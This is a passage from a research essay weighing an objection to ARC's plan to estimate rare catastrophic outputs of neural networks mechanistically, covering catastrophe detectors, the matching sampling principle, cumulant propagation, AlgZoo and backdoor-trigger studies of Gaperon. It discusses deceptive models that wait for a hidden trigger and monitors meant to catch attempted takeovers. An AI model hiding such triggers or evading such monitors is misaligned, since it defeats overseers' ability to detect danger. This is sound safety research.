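Wu shares some of the discomfort. He puts "knows" in quotation marks, calls the standard "quite informal", and apologises for not being able to justify the word further. The planted formula is a clear case because the author's extra information is a specific list of 100 values. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, keeps no such list. It makes many small changes to the parameters, and neither ARC nor Wu has given a test to separate the features of the result that count as information training used from those that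 arose by accident.

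## Can the work be confined to the mechanisms that lead to the rare output?

An estimator might avoid step 3 by starting at the rare output and working backwards, analysing only the parts of the network that can cause it. For example, estimating how often a chatbot will threaten its user would not require working out how it converts miles to kilometres.

### Joining the detector to the network

ARC prepared for this approach in 2024 by treating the catastrophe detector C as the last part of the network. If C is itself a neural network, then running M and passing its output to C amounts to running one longer network, whose only output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. ARC writes it as a chain of n steps,

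C(M(x)) = f_{n−1}(… f_1(f_0(x)) …),

where each f is the calculation done by one layer. The estimator then has to work out what could make a single number at the end of the chain equal 1.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi describes the hope that a signal would travel back through C into M and pick out the parts of M that matter for catastrophes, so that the estimator would use no computing time on the rest. He says most of ARC's theoretical work in his last half year there assumed a detector of this kind, although ARC mostly saw the assumption as a stepping stone.

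The detector, C, may do much more computation than the network it checks, M. ARC's default detector has extra time and can question M about its suggestion and run experiments. If M runs 1,000 times to write out an action and C runs 99,000 times to examine it, C does 99% of the joined network's computation. An estimator working backwards has to analyze all of C's computation before it reaches M, and some of the conditions it finds on the way will make C raise a false alarm.

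### Three neurons and a branch

Hilton's 2032 example shows how tracing back could succeed. Let a, b and c be the outputs of his three neurons, each 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that the branch computes

max(0, a + b + c − 2).

This is 1 if all three neurons fire and 0 otherwise. An estimator that works back from the catastrophe to the branch can determine from the branch's parameters that it only has to estimate how often the three fire together.

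Suppose each of the three neurons fires on one input in 1,000. In 10,000 runs, each will fire about ten times, which gives its frequency to within about a third. If the neurons are independent, the tail probability is 10^-9, and the product of the three measured frequencies will typically be off by a factor of less than two. We can make this estimate by analysing only four units of the network, without learning which president's name makes the first neuron fire.

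In *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton adds that such an estimator implicitly identifies the part of the input distribution where all three conditions hold. The estimator may be unable to produce even one such input.

The estimator can stop this early only because each neuron fires often enough to observe. If one of them never fired in 10,000 runs, the estimator would have to go back another layer to find what could activate it. It would also have to trace further back to check whether the three neurons share a cause, which could make the true probability far higher than 10^-9. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before, so going back one more step usually means including a whole layer. Because the wiring alone rules out almost nothing, the estimator needs some measure of how much each part matters to the rare output to confine its work.

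Existing methods mostly use particular inputs to measure which mechanisms lead to an output, as Kulumba and colleagues did with Gaperon's French trigger. If the trigger is unknown, an estimator has no triggered runs to compare with ordinary ones.

Ordinary training also calculates gradients, which measure how a small change in each unit would change the output. In the three-neuron network, the gradients are zero whenever at most one neuron fires, because a small change to a, b or c leaves the branch at 0. Two or more fire together on only about three inputs in a million. The estimator therefore can't rely on gradients from ordinary runs, and has to work out from the parameters what happens at values the units hardly ever take.

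### A loss sensitive to the tail

ARC's layer-by-layer modelling works forwards from the input distribution and chooses features at each layer without considering how C will use them. Minimising the KL divergence can therefore drop ARC's "lethality" feature. For this reason, ARC wanted a loss that is sensitive to the errors that change the probability of catastrophe, and in 2024 it called defining one a major open question.

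One can write down a loss that does this in principle. Let v(x) be 1 if the activations x at some layer lead to a catastrophe and 0 if they don't. If R is the true distribution of activations at that layer and P is the estimator's model of it, the error that P passes on to the final estimate is

|E_P[v(x)] − E_R[v(x)]|,

where E_P and E_R are averages over draws from P and R. This loss takes no account of features that have no bearing on catastrophes, so a network's knowledge of miles and kilometres could drop out.

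However, v is unknown. We can test a given x by running the rest of the network on it, but finding an x for which v(x) = 1 may be as hard as finding a catastrophic input.

Just before the branch in Hilton's example, v is simple, because it equals 1 exactly when a, b and c all equal 1. One layer earlier, it depends on everything that could make the three neurons fire, and in most networks it will get more complicated with each earlier layer. An approximation to v would have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly counted one harmless set of activations in a million as catastrophic, it would give an estimate of about 10^-6 for an event with probability 10^-9. If it overlooked a second branch, the loss would not penalize the estimator for dropping the features that lead there. Designing a loss that is sensitive to the tail therefore already requires some knowledge of what produces the tail.

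### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi calls capacity allocation "crucial for explaining anything interesting at all", but says that ARC had no plan for passing a signal back from C during his time there. He did not feel that assuming a detector had brought ARC much closer to a solution. ARC recommends his posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

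Matolcsi gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory connecting the two facts. By most standards, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. But an algorithm rewarded for finding the connection might use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the part of the network that hides deception. Under the plan Matolcsi knew, that budget was a fixed percentage of the computing used to train the model.

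A commenter under the article defended ARC's hope by comparing it with gradient descent. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive from a general rule. Training determines this by lowering the loss, and a suitable loss for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi answered that a network learns whatever improves its performance, whereas an explanation has to cover scheming even where scheming contributes nothing to performance. He did not see what loss would make an explanation cover scheming without also covering everything else that contributes nothing.

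Even a good signal from C would come only after pre-training, which uses much of a language model's training computation. During pre-training the model learns to predict the next token, so there are no suggested actions for C to judge. Yet ARC planned to build its explanation alongside the model from the beginning. At this stage the explanation would have to account for something like the model's success at prediction, generally enough that ARC could later turn it into an explanation of any particular behaviour. Matolcsi found this daunting. He also thought that if a company were only doing further training on a model it had pre-trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask the company to start again from scratch.

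*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of ARC's researchers, keeps to the plan of recording each new structure as training adds it. ARC can't wait until training is over, because a finished network may be too scrambled to analyse.

This is hard to reconcile with tracing back from the rare output. During training, nobody knows which structures will later contribute to a catastrophe, so the record has to include them all. An estimator that then worked back from C would be selecting from a record that was already complete.

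### The reply from 2026

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's article, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC no longer needs anything like capacity allocation to explain the network itself. The researcher mentions being back at ARC and is probably Paul Christiano, who announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026).

In 2025, ARC imagined an estimator that received a quantity to estimate and an explanation to help estimate it. The newer design adds a computing budget, so G_m(X | π) is the estimate of X using explanation π and budget m. The explanation can be empty if X comes from a network with random parameters, but if training has given the network a lot of structure, π has to describe it. For a network with a trillion parameters, the researcher hopes for a single π of roughly the same size that helps answer typical questions about it.

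A network's behaviour also contains endless details that follow no pattern. π omits these details, and the estimator computes more of them as m increases. ARC's function of ten random bits already had this division. The explanation listed the ten bits, and a calculation gave the 49%.

The researcher uses chess to show how far this goes beyond the earlier plan. ARC used to think that an explanation might have to accept the value of a queen as an unexplained fact. It now expects to predict how much losing the queen lowers a particular model's chance of beating a particular opponent, and to do so more accurately than playing out games would.

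People ask specific questions only after the explanation exists. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, someone from ARC says that nobody would ever get the answer "the model is not trying to play chess well". People would instead ask how likely the model is to win the current game, and the estimate would be lower in games where it wasn't trying. To detect an attempted takeover, they might ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong.

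ARC therefore aims to explain all the structure the network has learned. Its explanation would include how the chatbot converts miles to kilometres, even if that has nothing to do with a catastrophe. But ARC's reason differs from the claim in step 3 that nobody can estimate even one tail probability accurately without modelling everything. The researcher argues instead that choosing what to explain was a source of difficulty, and that learning all the structure removes the need to choose. ARC's explanation may well contain far more than any single estimate requires.

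The change of plan is still some evidence for step 3. ARC had strong reasons to want a narrower method and spent time looking for one before moving to a broader aim. This suggests that confining the work is hard, but does not show that it is impossible. ARC does not accept the strongest version of step 3, that the estimator must also model the patternless details.

The new plan may require less tracing back. If a question takes n bits to specify, the researcher allows the estimator up to about n bits of advice in addition to π. A question about a rare catastrophe is very specific. In a network with a billion neurons, naming Hilton's three takes about 90 bits, much less than specifying a detector. But the allowance limits only the length of the advice, and someone or something still has to find the right three neurons among more than 10^26 possible choices.

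The search is short if π already describes the branch. ARC would expect π to do so, because training put the branch there and the explanation follows training. But if the process that builds π scores it on typical questions, π may omit a branch that rarely runs, for the same reason that an SAE misses rare features.

The researcher grants that the new agenda looks much more ambitious, but thinks the difficulty now lies in its earlier steps and that the later ones look more plausible. ARC has long worried about finding explanations. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes ARC's plan to find explanations for important behaviours and calls that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which it must identify structure and use it to improve an estimate, and that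 continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He gives less than even odds that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it.

### Facts that come from the world

The aim of explaining everything applies only to computation. A language model's behaviour also depends on facts about its data, such as the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", and nothing inside the network explains them. Matolcsi calls these facts empirical regularities, and they are what worries him most about ARC's plan. An explanation has to assume some of them. But if it could also assume that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, it would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation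 may assume.

The returning researcher replies that ARC needs only a preference for simple facts, not a dividing line. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is a simple fact, which the model stores in a tiny set of parameters. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model, because stating it requires specifying the model. A learning method that favours simple hypotheses would therefore not adopt it as a fact about the data, and would have to derive the good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's computation.

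ARC is willing to learn the simple facts from samples, but not to judge the model that way. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, this is because training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature this way.

Learning about the data from samples can greatly improve estimates of the probability of rare outputs. Suppose that each input is a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and that a network fails on inputs above 6. If the true mean is 0, the failure probability is about 10^-9, and 10,000 sampled inputs will almost certainly include no failures. But their average gives the mean to within about 0.01, and the failure probability calculated from it is typically within about 6% of the true one.

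The calculation assumes that all the inputs follow the normal distribution. Suppose one input in a million comes from a different source and always exceeds 6. There is a 99% chance that the 10,000 samples include none of these inputs. The estimate would then still be about 10^-9, while the true probability is about a thousand times higher. This can happen even if no one designed the data to mislead. Rare inputs can therefore cause errors, as can the rare pathways described in the objection, and a full analysis of the network wouldn't remove the errors that come from the data.

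The researcher acknowledges that allocating capacity remains a problem, since someone must decide which facts about the data to model. The researcher proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, believing that this will include everything the model could have learned about its environment. That would help against deliberate failures, because a deceptive model can only wait for a signal it has learned something about. It offers less protection against accidents, which can result from inputs that neither the model nor the explanation has learned about.

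People discussing Matolcsi's article considered avoiding data altogether by adding a third network to the chain, which would turn random numbers into realistic inputs. The probability that C fires would then be a purely mathematical quantity, with no unknown distribution in it. But developers would have to train the input generator on real data, so anyone trying to explain its behaviour would encounter the same regularities. An ARC researcher in the discussion agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid this issue.

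ARC has postponed most of this work. According to the overview, ARC has spent very little time on real data, though it now sees a series of well-defined technical questions where it once had no approach. The returning researcher wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first, and expects that ARC could then test its ideas about data fairly quickly. Matolcsi had suspected that ARC was avoiding the part of its project most likely to fail. After the researcher's update, he said he no longer followed the work closely enough to continue the argument.

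## Is a complete account for estimation the same as reverse engineering?

If ARC explains all the structure that a network has learned, an estimator will have an account with no mechanism missing. According to step 4 of the objection, anyone who builds such an account has reverse engineered the network. Whether this is true depends on what reverse engineering includes.

### Four demands

Someone who sets out to reverse engineer a network may want any of four things from the result:

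- coverage: the account includes every mechanism in the network;
- function: it identifies what each mechanism computes, for example that a certain neuron holds the largest number so far;
- generality: it is enough to answer any question about the network's behaviour;
- readability: a person can follow it.

An account can have some of these properties without the others. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned to play board games without any training data. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the entire network. This program accounts for every parameter, and a programmer could read it in an afternoon, but it doesn't show what any neuron computes. Using it would also mean repeating the training, so *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests supplementing it with longer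 programs that run faster.

A table of the network's output on every possible input would fully specify its behaviour without describing any mechanism, though for 100-bit inputs it would have about 10^30 rows. Readable accounts can also be incomplete. In the Gaperon models, researchers found features that clearly represented French and German, but activations rebuilt from such features lost most of the signal from the backdoor trigger.

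Estimating a tail probability can require less than reverse engineering the network. The estimator only has to produce one number, so its account of the network doesn't need to answer other questions. The account doesn't always need to explain what a mechanism computes, either. In ARC's example of a network that computes the same complicated bit twice, the estimator gets the exact answer without using the rule behind the bit. And since the estimator is an algorithm, the account doesn't have to be readable by people. Omitting mechanisms matters to the extent that they could contribute to the tail.

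If reverse engineering means coverage alone, step 4 is true by definition. But the objection is then much weaker, because its conclusion is only that an estimator needs some model of every part. Reverse engineering usually also means working out what each part computes, and step 4 is false under that definition.

A defender of step 4 could reply that, in practice, nobody will get coverage without function. An estimator may have to work out a lot about what two layers of a trained network compute to detect that they compute the same bit. This may be true, but it is a claim about how hard estimation is, and step 4 as stated doesn't establish it.

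Knowing the function of every part may not be enough. *A Mike's-Eye View* considers analysing a model one neuron at a time, because a single neuron can't be deceptively aligned. This would fail because deception depends on how the components interact. ARC instead looks for pieces that are simple and independent of each other, so that they "can't conspire against you".

### The matching sampling principle

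ARC has a conjecture about what an estimator could do with a full explanation, called the matching sampling principle. *Competing with sampling* starts with a simple version of it. M_θ is a network with parameters θ, joined to its catastrophe detector, and x is a string of random bits. The estimator G receives the parameters, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator, and every setting of its parameters has an explanation, that together meet these conditions for every ε above zero:

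|π| ≤ O(|θ|)

running time ≤ O(Time(M_θ) / ε²)

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)]

Here O(…) means "at most a constant times", and E and Var are the average and variance over random x. The explanation can be no longer than a constant times the number of parameters. The estimator gets about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network. Its squared error can't exceed ε² times the variance of the output, which is the expected squared error from averaging the outputs of 1/ε² runs on random inputs.

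For example, if ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the variance is 1/4, so the estimate can be wrong by up to half a percentage point.

ARC limits the length of the explanation π partly because it wants to learn π alongside the parameters. It also thinks an object can't contain much more structure than its own size, unless by an "outrageous coincidence".

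The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC has not formally defined. Suppose that π gives no reason to expect any output except 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the estimator checks. A sampling method would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits, because it has no structural reason to treat the unchecked inputs like the checked ones. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator would return 1 only if it had that explanation.

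This version of the principle has a loophole. Nothing prevents π from simply containing the correct value of E[M_θ(x)], which G could then copy without using any of the network's structure. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, a random context c. The estimator now has to estimate the average output over x for a given c, and the accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

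Each context c in effect defines a different question about the network, and π must be fixed before anyone knows which context will be used. If c has 100 bits, a list of all the answers would need about 10^30 entries, far more than the length limit allows for any real network. ARC says it is willing to endorse this version.

The random context adds some generality, but not enough to require answering every question, because the error only has to be small on average over contexts. ARC can't demand accuracy on every context, because c might encode an arbitrary program for the network to run. The estimator would then have to predict the behavior of the worst possible program without any advice about it, since π can't depend on c.

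In ARC's safety plan, an adversary searches for input distributions that make catastrophes likely. These distributions are not chosen at random, so an estimator that does well on average could still do badly on exactly the ones the adversary finds. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) consider the related problem of networks whose parameters an adversary has chosen. They think estimators for such networks will probably need access to the process that selected the parameters.

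### "Full, algorithmic understanding"

ARC says its goal is "full, algorithmic understanding", and describes most interpretability research as aiming for a partial, human understanding. The word "full" is evidence for the objection, because it means the researchers who have worked longest on mechanistic estimates of tail probabilities think they need to account for all the learned structure.

The word "algorithmic" counts against the objection. ARC expects networks to contain structures far too complex for people to understand fully. If reverse engineering has to produce an account that people can understand, ARC plans to estimate tail probabilities without reverse engineering. In *AlgZoo*, ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not" as interpretability.

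People can't check an unreadable explanation by reading it, and the estimator can't always check it either. *Competing with sampling* concludes that requiring explanations the estimator can verify would increase the estimator's running time by a factor of roughly the size of θ. For a network with a billion parameters, each estimate could take about a billion times as long. ARC therefore prefers to rely on a guarantee about the procedure that produces the explanations.

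People would then need to understand that procedure and the estimator, even if they never understood the network. ARC's priorities seem to reflect this. ARC is running a contest on estimation methods, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve a prize for the method that most improves understanding of how to estimate from a network's parameters. According to the guidelines, ARC is less interested in methods that depend on finely tuned constants or on opaque code optimised by a language model.

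*AlgZoo* also provides evidence that estimation and full understanding are different tasks. ARC generally considers it easier to match the accuracy of sampling than to fully understand a network. This judgement comes from experience with small models and concerns estimates of average accuracy, not of rare outputs.

### When zero is a good enough answer

The matching sampling principle requires little when the output is rare. The arithmetic below follows from the accuracy condition, though ARC's statement of the principle does not include it.

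Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is p = 10^-12 and the estimator has a budget of 10^6 runs, so ε² = 10^-6. The output is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), or about 10^-12. The permitted squared error is 10^-6 × 10^-12 = 10^-18, which permits an error of 10^-9. An estimator that always returns 0 is off by only 10^-12, well within that limit.

An answer of 10^-9 would pass too, although it is a thousand times too high and could lead to a very different decision about the network.

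In general, an answer of 0 passes as long as the budget is below about 1/p runs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues likewise state that sampling with N runs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. The principle requires the estimator to match sampling, which is useless for rare outputs at any practical budget.

Adding the random context changes the result only if the catastrophe is common in some contexts. Suppose it happens half the time in one context in a million, and never in the others. Always answering 0 then gives an average squared error of 2.5 × 10^-7, but the error allowed for a budget of a million runs is only 2.5 × 10^-13. So the estimator has to recognise the dangerous contexts, as a sampler would after a few runs. But if the catastrophe has a probability of 10^-12 in every context, the estimator can still answer 0 every time.

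Requiring the condition to hold for every ε is more demanding. With a budget of 10^14 runs, the permitted error is 10^-13, so an answer of 0 fails. Since π has to be the same for all budgets, it might have to describe the rare mechanism to meet the condition at this budget, and an estimator with a small budget could then use that description too. But π could also omit the mechanism and leave the estimator to find it with its enormous budget. ARC expects something like this when the estimator must handle random programs with no explanation. As the estimator's budget grows, it would probably have to search systematically for structure.

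An estimator can therefore match sampling at practical compute budgets without modelling rare mechanisms. It could omit Hilton's 2032 branch from its model and still meet ARC's standard at 10^6 runs. Accuracy in the tail depends on whether, as ARC hopes, an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also state a broader conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the training process. In Wu and Hilton's experiment, importance sampling typically came within a factor of about five on the four-layer model, so a mechanistic estimator that matched it could not answer 0 for those rare outputs. But if a dedicated pathway is so well hidden that no practical procedure detects it, there may be no procedure to match that does better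 than answering 0.

### Networks with random parameters

The best evidence for ARC's hope comes from untrained networks. Wilson Wu (not Hilton's earlier co-author Gabriel Wu), Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks made of fully connected layers. They drew the parameters at random and estimated each network's average output on normally distributed inputs without running the network.

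Their method, cumulant propagation, summarises the activations at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Use the layer's parameters to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums that its neurons receive.
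3. Approximate the effect of the activation function, which in most of the tests replaced negative values with zero, by the first few terms of a series.
4. Repeat for each layer, keeping only cumulants up to some order K, and read off the average output at the end.

The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best version needs less time than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of neurons in a layer). The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies when the required error is small enough.

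In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width, and their measurements roughly agree. With K = 3, going from 8 to 32 layers would multiply the squared error by about 64, whereas the error from sampling doesn't grow with depth.

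These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but cumulant propagation often took longer to run than sampling. ARC attributes this to not having seriously optimised the code for hardware.

The researchers also tested rare events. They replaced the final activation function with a threshold, so that each output was 1 if its weighted sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The network was 256 neurons wide and had four hidden layers, counting the threshold. Their method, with K = 3, used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. For probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695, or about 2 × 10^-6, its relative error was under 30%. It beat all the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

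At a probability of 2 × 10^-6, the matching sampling principle allows a relative error of about 1,000%, so the method was more than 30 times as accurate as the principle requires. This is the clearest case so far of a mechanistic estimator beating sampling by more in the tail than on ordinary averages.

The experiment also shows that an estimator can use every parameter of a network without anyone having identified what any neuron is for. In a random network, there may be nothing to identify. However, these rare events are extreme values of a sum, which come from the same mechanisms as ordinary outputs. A random network has no 2032 branch, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find one.

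Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their activations are close to normally distributed, so the low-order corrections matter most. In a trained network, some high-order corrections may matter far more than the rest, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, is to update the advice after each step of training.

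The researchers saw a hint of this difficulty when they used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks.

*Competing with sampling* describes an early attempt to handle a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. ARC's approach puts large tables of coefficients into the explanation, which fit within the length limit if the hidden layer is wide enough for the sampling budget. Such an explanation would be an unreadable list of numbers. In 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on using the tables but had not solved the problem.

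### A contest to fix the problem with depth

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to improve on cumulant propagation. Entrants write a program that receives the parameters of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. ARC concedes in the announcement that its own methods "break down as the depth grows" and that even the step of handling random networks is incomplete.

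The organisers have changed the size of the networks twice, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describe:

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10^10 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10^11 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10^12 |

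If each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, all three budgets allow about 65,000 runs of the network. The ratio of depth to width, which matters most in Wu and colleagues' conjecture, rose from 1/32 in the warm-up to 1/8 in Phase 1, then fell to 1/64 in Phase 2. If the conjecture is right, cumulant propagation was hardest in Phase 1 and should work better on the Phase 2 networks than on the warm-up networks.

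The best entries in the warm-up appear to have combined ARC's third-order method with learned networks that took that method's estimates as inputs. These hybrids may predict well, but a learned correction is not obviously mechanistic, since it relies on new networks resembling the ones it was trained on.

Phase 2 of the contest closes on 17 October 2026. According to AIcrowd, the final ranking will come from running each team's chosen entry on new networks after the deadline, so nobody yet knows how much the contest has improved on the best existing methods. Even a decisive win for a mechanistic method would have limited relevance to the objection, because the contest scores estimates of average outputs, not tail probabilities, and uses only untrained networks.

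### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

*AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each, that ARC published as a challenge to researchers who want to understand networks completely. ARC has spent the most time on a group of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second largest.

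The smallest network ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x_0 and x_1. It gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries, so its error is a fairly rare output. ARC estimated the error rate from the parameters. When the two numbers are close together, the network compares a_0 × x_0 with a_1 × x_1, where a_0 and a_1 differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore goes wrong only for inputs in the thin wedges between the line where x_0 = x_1 and the line where its answer changes. The wedges take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the possible inputs, or about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

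ARC considers this network fully understood. It measures an explanation by counting bits of surprise, where one bit corresponds to a fact that had an even chance of being false. An explanation counts as full if it contains no more surprise than the selection that training applied to the network. Checking the signs and sizes of parameters contributed 14 bits, comparing coefficients away from the wedges contributed 4, and finding that a_0 and a_1 are nearly equal in two regions contributed about 22, for a total of 40. ARC thinks this plausibly meets the standard.

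In this example, estimating the rare output and reverse engineering the network involved the same work. The analysis identifies what the network does in every case. But ARC reached the estimate by checking the cases almost one by one. The number of cases grows exponentially with depth, so in deeper networks the same method would soon need far more facts than the network has parameters.

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters and takes three numbers as input. ARC used approximate symmetries to estimate the network's 98.5% accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. It is less sure that it fully understands this network.

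The next network that ARC seriously attempted has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found readable descriptions for five of its 16 hidden neurons. One approximately stores the largest number before the most recent one. Using the same idea, ARC built a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate.

None of this produced an adequate estimate of the original network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its handmade version. It also ignored the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC could explain in readable terms what part of the network does, but the explanation did not cover enough of the network to produce an adequate estimate. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research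 breakthrough.

The difficulty of AlgZoo gives the objection some support. If a trained network with 432 parameters is too large for a competitive mechanistic estimate of its ordinary accuracy, we shouldn't expect one soon for the probability of a language model's rare outputs. But AlgZoo doesn't show that an estimator has to reverse engineer the network, because ARC thinks a successful method would have to be mainly algorithmic, and people might not be able to understand what it finds.

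### How much interpretability research has explained

Interpretability researchers can't easily say what percentage of a large model's behaviour they have explained, partly because, as *AlgZoo* points out, there is still confusion about what counts as an explanation. ARC argues that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Earlier researchers tried to fully understand networks that match brackets or do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). But ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo models, as judged by ARC's surprise measure.

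The 2026 studies of Gaperon are an example of partial understanding. The researchers knew the triggers in advance and studied only one of the models' behaviours, language switching.

Counting the features that people can name is less informative for estimating a tail probability than measuring how much of a rare trigger's signal remains when the activations are rebuilt from those features.
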